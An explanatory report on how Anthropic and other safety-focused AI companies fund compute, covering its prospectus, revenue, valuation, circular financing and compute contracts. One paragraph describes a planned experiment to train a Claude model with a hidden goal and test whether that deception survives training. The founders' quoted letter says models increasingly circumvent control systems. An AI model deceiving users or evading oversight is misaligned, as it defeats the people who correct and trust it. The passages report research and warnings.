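# Fundraising, compute and valuation at safety-focused AI companies

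## Why would a company founded for AI safety raise billions and sell products?

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of AI models that businesses build into their own software and individuals use directly. Seven former OpenAI researchers and engineers started the company in 2021 after losing faith in OpenAI's approach to safety, The Irish Times reported in 2026. They thought advanced AI might do enormous harm and that people worried about this should help build it. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and its shares began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026.

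OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Google's DeepMind have also named safety as part of their purpose and needed very large sums of money. Outsiders can examine Anthropic most closely because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's founders argue that raising and earning this much money serves the safety aim. Critics doubt this, and their doubt is easier to judge knowing what the money is for.

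### Training, serving and compute

A language model such as Claude is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which are set by training. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text. Developers then train the model further using grades that people or other models give its answers. The whole process takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the developer pays for them before any customer pays for the result.

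Once a model is trained, its numbers stay fixed, but serving it to customers means the chips have to run the calculation again for every word or part of a word it writes. Each answer costs little, but millions of people ask for answers all day, so the total cost is large and grows with sales. The industry calls the chips, data centres and electricity used for training and serving "compute". In 2025 compute accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Customers paid the company nearly $4.6 billion that year, which was less than it spent on compute.

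Developers keep buying more compute because models improve predictably when trained with more compute and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Several people who later founded Anthropic made the idea precise in 2019. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its fullest early statement of purpose, Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, both OpenAI models, to about 250 times more compute. It guessed that the largest training runs would grow roughly a thousandfold over the following five years. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a company that stops buying compute soon falls behind the frontier.

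### Valuation, dilution and run rate

Investors supply money in exchange for shares. Suppose a company's founders own all 90 million of its shares, and the company sells 10 million new ones for $1 billion. The buyer has paid $100 a share and owns 10% of the company. At that price, all 100 million shares are worth $10 billion, which is the company's valuation, although the company has received only $1 billion. The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 90%, which is called dilution. A "fully diluted" valuation also counts options and shares that the company has yet to issue.

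If the company sells another 10% a year later for $3 billion, its valuation is $30 billion. The founders' stake falls to 81% but is worth $24.3 billion on paper, up from $9 billion the year before. A higher valuation also lets the owners raise the same sum by selling less of the company. To raise $1 billion, they would sell a tenth of a company worth $10 billion, but only a hundredth of one worth $100 billion. If the valuation falls, they have to sell a much larger share to raise the same amount. That may be why Anthropic's founders included this advice from their partners in the prospectus, as quoted by The Irish Times: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth."

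A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which makes a run rate of about $67 billion. Over the twelve months to the end of September, it took in only about $35 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compares the quarterly and twelve-month figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic will take in $67 billion over a year only if customers keep paying at the third-quarter pace. Many of them have no long-term contract and can stop at any time, as the company acknowledged in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

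### The founding argument

The case for a safety company that behaves like this has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. The most important safety research needs frontier models.
3. Frontier models need a great deal of capital.
4. Revenue supplies capital, and commercial success also brings influence over other developers and over governments.

If all four premises hold, people who care about safety should build frontier models, raise money and sell products. This argument is a reconstruction from several texts, and Anthropic has argued for some premises much harder than for others.

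In *Core views*, Anthropic based its forecast of powerful AI on the scaling laws and on a list of supposed barriers, such as logical reasoning, that AI had overcome since 2019. It acknowledged that the whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded", and wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since sounded more certain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the arrival of such AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that more than a decade of evidence supported the scaling laws.

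The argument depends on powerful AI arriving whether or not Anthropic builds it, which is a stronger claim than a forecast that it will arrive. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted a passage, apparently Anthropic's own, that says the company is making a "calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. Scaling laws can't establish that condition, because they predict what more compute would yield but not who will pay for it or how soon. Anthropic is now one of the largest buyers of compute, so some of the evidence that powerful AI is coming is Anthropic's own spending.

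In 2023, Anthropic put most effort into arguing that safety research needs frontier models, and called this "a major reason" for its existence. It gave four grounds. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models; one example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training by following written principles. Researchers need to see how a method behaves as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can prove it. In a footnote, Anthropic added that renting access to someone else's model is not enough, because interpretability research (working out what happens inside a model) and experiments on training need the model itself.

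Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an experiment planned the same year by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who wanted to build a version of Claude that would deceive its users. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a private one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the deception would survive the standard training method in which human ratings steer a model's behaviour. The co-founder Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume that it would, and said that either outcome would be interesting. Hubinger added that if the deception disappeared, the team might not have tried hard enough to create it. Nobody can run such a test through a customer's account, because it requires retraining the model. This is a good reason to own a capable model, but a much weaker reason for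 that model to be among the best in the world.

The claim that frontier models need capital is the least controversial step in the argument. In 2023, Anthropic could still say that training one cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and it took this as a sign of "a lot more room for further growth".

The early texts argue least for selling products. *Core views* does not argue that customers should pay for safety research. The closest it comes is a remark that a safety organisation needs practice in getting research into real systems quickly, and a hope that other developers will invest more in safety if safety methods also make models more valuable. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed, which shows that a company could build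 a strong model at that time without selling it. Computing costs above $7 billion a year have to be funded somehow, and money from customers, unlike money from investors, does not require the company to give up shares.

The argument about influence came later. Amodei hoped that Anthropic's growing weight in the industry would help him affect its direction, according to Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. However, revenue does not automatically go to safety, because growth increases the other demands on the budget as well as the budget itself. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and told investors that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, as Hindustan Times reported in *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

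### From the 2021 charter to the 2026 prospectus

The company's legal purpose has barely changed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and Willison (2026) compared versions of that charter. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the ending to "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), keeps that meaning. Neither wording mentions research, the frontier or sales. Both commit the company to developing advanced AI, and "responsibly" is the only word in either about how to do it.

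Anthropic's reasoning about its purpose has changed much more than the purpose itself. *Core views* was an essay for people who wanted to know why a safety group was training large models, whereas the founders' 2026 letter introduces an offer to sell shares. In 2023 Anthropic worried that developers would fail to control very capable systems, and that rapid progress would disrupt society and set off races between companies or nations. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the new letter, signed by all seven founders, lists four categories of risk: misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption. The founders now present customers as part of the remedy. They describe selling AI to governments as a way to "build technological state capacity", and promise to work with free societies as "a counterweight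 to authoritarian abuse".

They also present the mission as a commercial asset. According to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, on the Greek business site newmoney, they argue that it helps the company attract talented staff, and they ask future shareholders not to regard buying shares as a mere transaction. The prospectus promises a "different approach from that of a typical company", as quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. "Company Purpose", always capitalized, appears 42 times in its 318 pages, by the count in the Los Angeles Times commentary. The disclaimer "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" appears once.

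Anthropic's account of the present danger has changed the most. In *Core views* it wrote that the AI systems of the time posed no "imminent concern". In 2026, The Irish Times reported, the founders wrote that their models "have become better able to circumvent" the systems meant to keep them in line. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* highlighted the warning that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Anthropic's remedy is still to build AI, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls the prospectus's central paradox: Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful AI is more likely to act in dangerous ways.

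Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's prospectus is. Hindustan Times counted about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business among the draft's 261 main pages. Mowshowitz read the published version and thought that Anthropic plays down the danger, treats the control of AI systems as a fairly ordinary problem, and wants a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. The page count is weak evidence against him, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a long list can still be mild in tone.

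### The standard objections

Critics make three objections to the founding argument. The first is that the company speeds up what it fears. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a page of reading notes, complained that Anthropic had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, and that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". The second is that incentives drift. The Los Angeles Times commentary gives the example of Google, which went public under the motto "Don't be evil" and seven years later was charged by the Federal Trade Commission with deceptive breaches of its users' privacy. The third is that researchers can do safety work without training frontier models. Anthropic raised this objection itself in *Core views*, where it imagined a situation in which "smaller and less capable models" would be enough, but denied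 that this was the actual situation.

The worry about acceleration has grown since 2023, when Anthropic declined to publish most of its work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. Mowshowitz now reads the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also told investors that competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff or its own rapid growth could pull it away from its mission, according to newmoney. The Google comparison is only one case, and "Don't be evil" was a motto, whereas Anthropic's purpose is a clause in its charter, but the comparison does show that a sincere statement in a prospectus guarantees little.

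Anthropic's research plans of 2023 also lend some support to the view that much safety research can be done on small models. *Core views* reported progress in interpretability on small language models. Anthropic also planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to be dangerous, and ruled out doing so with models capable of serious harm. But small models cannot show whether a finding still holds for large ones, which justifies giving someone access to frontier models. Whether the people who need that access must also train and sell the models depends on what else could fund it.

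Other founders have funded AI research differently. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Safe Superintelligence, which a former OpenAI chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised money from investors for research and put off selling products. DeepMind joined Google, which could fund DeepMind's research from its other businesses.

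## How does investors' money become compute, revenue and more investment?

Anthropic has no parent company to fund it, so it relies on money from investors and, increasingly, from customers. Its first funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in May 2021, raised $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI, according to a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Five years later, one round raised $65 billion.

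Anthropic repeatedly went through the same funding cycle. It spent investors' money on compute, used the compute to train models and run them for customers, and showed the growing sales to investors, who bought more shares at a higher price. It used that money to buy more compute. Since the prospectus came out, outsiders have been able to put a figure on each step.

### What compute cost and what customers paid

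Customers paid Anthropic $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Spending on compute grew more slowly. The operating result in the last column below is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's financing.

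| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | about $2.4bn | about 630% | –$2.98bn |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | 201% | –$2.14bn |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.43bn | $5.00bn | 146% | –$5.92bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 72% | –$1.67bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 48% | +$0.97bn |
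| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 58% | –$0.57bn |

Most of these figures come from the prospectus and its first amendment, as reported by Sacra, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of the half-year and quarterly figures are calculated from them. The 2024 compute figure is rougher because it is based on a report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) that compute spending rose threefold in 2025.

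In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent two dollars on compute for every dollar customers paid it. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents per dollar, and it made its first operating profit. The next quarter its compute spending rose to 58 cents per dollar, and it made a loss.

Part of the reason is that Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and customers wanted more than it had booked. It bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It also recorded a charge of about $2 billion that quarter for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, so the loss is poor evidence that the business could no longer cover its costs. The expensive compute did reduce profitability, however.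 Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donations and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

The critic Ed Zitron had been much more pessimistic a year earlier. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes Zitron's finding that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud division $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. The amended prospectus reports revenue of $2.545 billion for those months, almost exactly matching the estimate. Zitron also argued that the gap between Anthropic's income and its cloud bills would widen as the company became more successful, but the following year's results contradicted this.

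Amodei seems to have seen the problem similarly. According to Fortune (2026), he said in December 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because revenue adds to profit on an income statement, while a data centre reduces it.

### Why the cycle has to keep turning

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic therefore can't rely on one good model for years, as a drug company can rely on a patent. Customers move to newer models, and competitors soon offer something similar to the old one for less. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones such as Claude by about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells one of its models at half the price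 of Claude Opus 5.5.

The price of processing a fixed amount of text fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to data from the investment research firm Morningstar cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

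Cheaper models don't necessarily reduce sales. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, claimed that Anthropic's run rate had probably jumped in October, just after the price cuts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s S-1 Draws Reactions* (2026). Open models handled more than half of the text that passed through Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money that developers spent there. Developers seem to use cheap models for bulk work and pay Anthropic for the rest, which could explain how its sales can grow while prices fall.

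The marketing professor Daniel McCarthy estimated a gross margin of 85.4% from the prospectus, with "some caveats here, nothing fatal". Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. If this figure holds for the second quarter and covers all the compute that paying customers used, serving them cost at most $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion compute bill. Most of the rest would have gone on research and training. This is a rough inference, and Sacra warns that the company's ratio of revenue to compute spending does not establish a gross margin.

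If it is about right, Anthropic could become extremely profitable tomorrow by ceasing to train new models. The profits would probably fade, at a speed that depends on competitors. The 80% figure is easy to misread here, because customers switch to the newest Claude when there is one, and many would presumably keep using the old one if nobody offered anything better. If every developer paused at once, Anthropic might lose little revenue for some time, but if it paused alone, it could lose a great deal. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic warned investors that its safety work might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

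Anthropic also needs to grow because it has promised to buy far more compute than it now uses. Its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out.

### Who the customers are

In 2025, two customers, whom Anthropic did not name, each accounted for 12% of its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But in the first nine months of 2026, no customer reached 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

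The Indian Express reports that customers outside Anthropic's top five brought in 64% of revenue in the first quarter of the year and 79% in the third. Quarterly revenue from the top five roughly doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while revenue from everyone else rose from about $3 billion to more than $13 billion. So Anthropic became less dependent on its biggest customers even though they spent more.

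Over the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much in total as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who cut back or left.

But customers can cut back just as easily. About 80% of revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so they can spend less without canceling anything. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that it had yet to book, which is less than it took in during the previous three months. Some customers are also potential competitors. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released its own legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

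Some of Anthropic's revenue also comes from customers it would be better off without. It estimates that customers it later found breaking its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that they probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement reduces its sales.

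### How much of the valuation is revenue and how much is price

A company's valuation equals its run rate multiplied by what investors will pay for each dollar of run rate. The valuation can double because the run rate doubled or because investors will pay twice as much for the same run rate. Dividing each round's valuation by the run rate at the time, then comparing the results across rounds, shows how much each factor contributed.

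Sacra lists the sums raised and most of the lead investors (those who negotiate the price of a round, which the others then accept). The run rates come from press reports. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025) gives $2 billion at the end of March 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) gives $4 billion in July 2025. Both figures for 2026 are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The size of the March 2025 round is from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025). The table leaves out the rounds between 2021 and 2025, since Anthropic had hardly any revenue to divide by at the time of most of them.

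| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A, May 2021 | $124m | – | Jaan Tallinn | none | – |
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | – | $2bn | 31 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | ICONIQ | $4bn | 46 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | GIC, Coatue | $14bn | 27 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | $47bn | 21 |

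From March 2025 to May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold, while its run-rate revenue rose more than twentyfold. Revenue growth therefore accounts for more than the whole increase, and investors were paying about a third less for each dollar of sales by the end. Revenue also grew faster than the valuation over a longer period. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that the September 2025 valuation was ten times that of early 2024, which makes the earlier figure about $18 billion. The run rate in January 2024 was $87 million, so investors were then paying around 210 times sales.

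The summer of 2025 is the exception, because Anthropic's valuation tripled while its run rate only doubled. Investor demand was so high that a planned $5 billion round grew to $13 billion. Part of the gap comes from the dates, since the run rate is from July and the round closed in September. Investors were also paying for expected growth. Anthropic forecast a run rate of $9 billion by the end of the year, and the $183 billion valuation was about 20 times that. It did reach about $9 billion, so in hindsight the valuation looks more reasonable than its ratio of 46 to the July run rate suggests.

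All of this depends on the run rates being accurate, and nobody outside the company could check them before the prospectus. They were fairly accurate. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 annualizes to $46 billion, close to the $47 billion Anthropic announced in May.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what counts as revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's marketplace, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it sets the price and delivers the service, and that standard accounting treats such a seller as the "principal" in the sale. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that amount would reduce revenue by about a sixth. If the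 same proportion applied to the run rate, the May 2026 ratio would rise from 21 to about 25. The accounting difference affects comparisons with OpenAI a good deal but has very little effect on the trend.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the difference that the company had used only $9.4 billion since its founding. It called this probably the most efficient growth "in the history of capitalism".

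The subtraction is correct but flattering, since most of the money was unspent only because it had just arrived. Six months earlier Anthropic had held only $20.28 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and the rounds of February and May then brought in $95 billion. Still, Anthropic did not need these rounds to pay its current bills, because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It raised the money for compute it had ordered but not yet received, with about $70 billion due in the year from October 2026. The cash also earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026).

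### Suppliers who are also investors

Some of Anthropic's largest investors also sell it compute. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions, and Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). Their combined investments so far equal nearly 30% of the capital Anthropic had raised by June. Microsoft is also both an investor and a supplier.

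The chipmakers fit the pattern less closely. Anthropic expects to spend more than $20 billion with AMD, which Mint lists in a group of suppliers, some of which already hold Anthropic shares or will after the listing. Much of the money for Nvidia's chips goes through two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, from which Anthropic has agreed to rent the chips for up to $86 billion.

Suppose Amazon invests one dollar in Anthropic, which pays it to Amazon's cloud division for computing time. Anthropic has raised a dollar and Amazon has recorded a dollar of cloud sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Amazon spends part of the dollar on electricity and chips, and still owns its stake in Anthropic.

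Now suppose a bank buys a dollar's worth of Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon would keep a fee, which Reuters calculated at about 16 cents for 2025, and pass the remaining 84 cents or so to Anthropic. Anthropic would then spend about 57 cents on compute, at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, and some of that would go to Amazon. Money flows back to Amazon in this case too, but it came from a customer paying to use Claude.

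Critics call the first kind of transaction circular financing. They worry that it makes demand look larger than it is, because the cloud company can report growing AI sales that it has paid for itself. A supplier can also afford to overpay for shares if it expects to get the money back as revenue. Circular financing also ties the companies' fortunes together. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than people expect: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive the revenue they were counting on.

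The criticism described Anthropic well in 2025 but describes it much less well now. The usual reply is that the revenue from outside customers is real. In 2025, though, that revenue fell $2.7 billion short of Anthropic's compute costs, so at least that much had to come from investors' money, some of which was Amazon's and Google's. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid $33.2 billion and compute cost $18.8 billion, so customers' payments could have covered all of the compute with about $14 billion left over.

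Most of Anthropic's revenue appears to come from customers that aren't also its suppliers. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as customers, among other things, and has not named its five largest accounts. But even if all five were cloud companies, 79% of revenue in the third quarter came from elsewhere. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, now spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude. Suppliers did not set the recent share prices either. ICONIQ, GIC, Coatue and the four leaders of the May 2026 round are investment firms, and they don't get their money back by selling Anthropic computing time.

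These replies don't resolve the International Monetary Fund's worry, which is about what happens if growth stops. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for compute but would have less customer revenue to pay them with, and it might turn to the same suppliers for the investments they have promised. OpenAI has been closer to that position. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that almost half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

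The arrangement gives the cloud companies considerable power over Anthropic. Their marketplaces handled 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed it. Their cut may also be growing, since partner fees rose by $2.7 billion, more than a third of marketplace sales in the first half of 2026. Some of those fees went to other partners, however. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices while selling competing models. *Anthropic's $80.7 Billion Loss Pre-IPO* (NDTV, 2026) reported that they have also held back computing capacity because they increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming".

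### Why a higher valuation produced a $72 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from the increase in the company's value.

Amazon and Google made much of their investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on a note that converts into 10 million shares, each worth $100. If the share price rises to $500, the note is worth $5 billion. Until the investor converts it, the company has to list the note as a debt at its current value. Accounting rules make the company record the $4 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone.

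The effect can be large. Alba and colleagues report that Amazon still holds about $6.2 billion of notes, convertible into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a listing price of $70 to $78. At the $74 midpoint, those shares would be worth about $136 billion.

Mowshowitz says the loss is real in some senses but not in others. Anthropic's other shareholders do bear a cost, because the company promised Amazon shares for a small fraction of what they would sell for now. But they would bear the same cost if Amazon had bought ordinary shares at the old price, and the accounts would then have shown no loss. Mowshowitz suggests treating the notes as already converted, which means counting Amazon's extra shares and ignoring the charge.

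Charges like the $72.4 billion one recur for as long as the notes are outstanding and the valuation keeps rising. Anthropic had already recorded one of roughly $34 billion in 2025, and it recorded another of $21.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although Muppidi and Hirsch describe the $72.4 billion as a one-time charge. About $7.6 billion of the remaining loss for the first half must have come from other items outside the running of the business, because the operating loss, which includes computing costs, was only $693 million. The Irish Times therefore can't be right that most of the remaining loss came from computing costs.

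When Anthropic's valuation rises, its investors can report profits on their stakes. The valuation nearly tripled in the September 2025 round, and Amazon reported a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake for that quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $10.7 billion of gains on shares it owned, partly from Anthropic. These were paper profits, because neither company had sold its stake.

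## Do long-term compute contracts make it harder to slow down?

Anthropic must make the payments under its compute contracts even if its shares lose value. In November 2026 the company reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and some running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models.

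Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft AI bill, listed its compute deals among his worries about what sort of company it is. Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The obvious fear is that a company with such large compute costs can't afford to stop, even when it has a good reason to.

### Guessing demand two years ahead

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to decide now how much compute it will want in two years. In February 2026 Amodei explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he didn't order as much as he could get. Anthropic had started the year with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, after growing tenfold every year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Amodei could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth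 that could stop me from going bankrupt". If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of what the compute would cost.

Amodei also gave a simplified example of what happens when the error is smaller. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to training and research, so the developer makes $50 billion. If customers want less, and serving them takes only $30 billion of the compute, they pay $90 billion at the same prices. The developer then loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute for research. If customers want more, and serving them takes $70 billion of the compute, the developer makes $110 billion but has only $30 billion left for research. Buying too little compute raises profits but leaves less compute for research, while buying too much does the opposite.

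In December 2025 Amodei did not know whether revenue the following year would reach $20 billion or $50 billion, a range he called a "cone of uncertainty", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025). Hindustan Times reported that the run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The analyst Dylan Patel had said on a podcast that Amodei's caution had left Anthropic badly placed compared with OpenAI. Anthropic conceded part of this in its prospectus, writing that it had "significantly underestimated our compute requirements" in the past, as quoted by Mint, and that the shortage had affected product development and deployment.

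Its purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the updated filing, according to Hindustan Times.

### The contracts and the ways out of them

The contract terms below come mainly from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with later amounts for Google and Microsoft from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). TPUs are AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces. A supplier commits an uncured material breach when it seriously breaks the contract and does not fix the problem.

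| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | about $161.2bn | five-year leases, some running since 2026 | Only on default |
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's uncured material breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125bn–$150bn, estimated | delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated; payments depend on capacity delivered |
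| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | $47.2bn–$49.2bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for Microsoft's uncured material breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | into 2033 | Only for missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
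| Lambda | about $41.3bn | into 2034 | $34.9bn can lapse if Lambda fails to secure a site in time; otherwise as for Nscale, roughly |
| AMD | expected to exceed $20bn | from 2027 | Only for AMD's uncured material breach |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum even if it leaves the chips idle. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft seen by Reuters, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). The large exception is the SpaceX deal, which Anthropic has the right to leave. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so leaving would save about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX has the same right, and could take the capacity away when Anthropic needed it.

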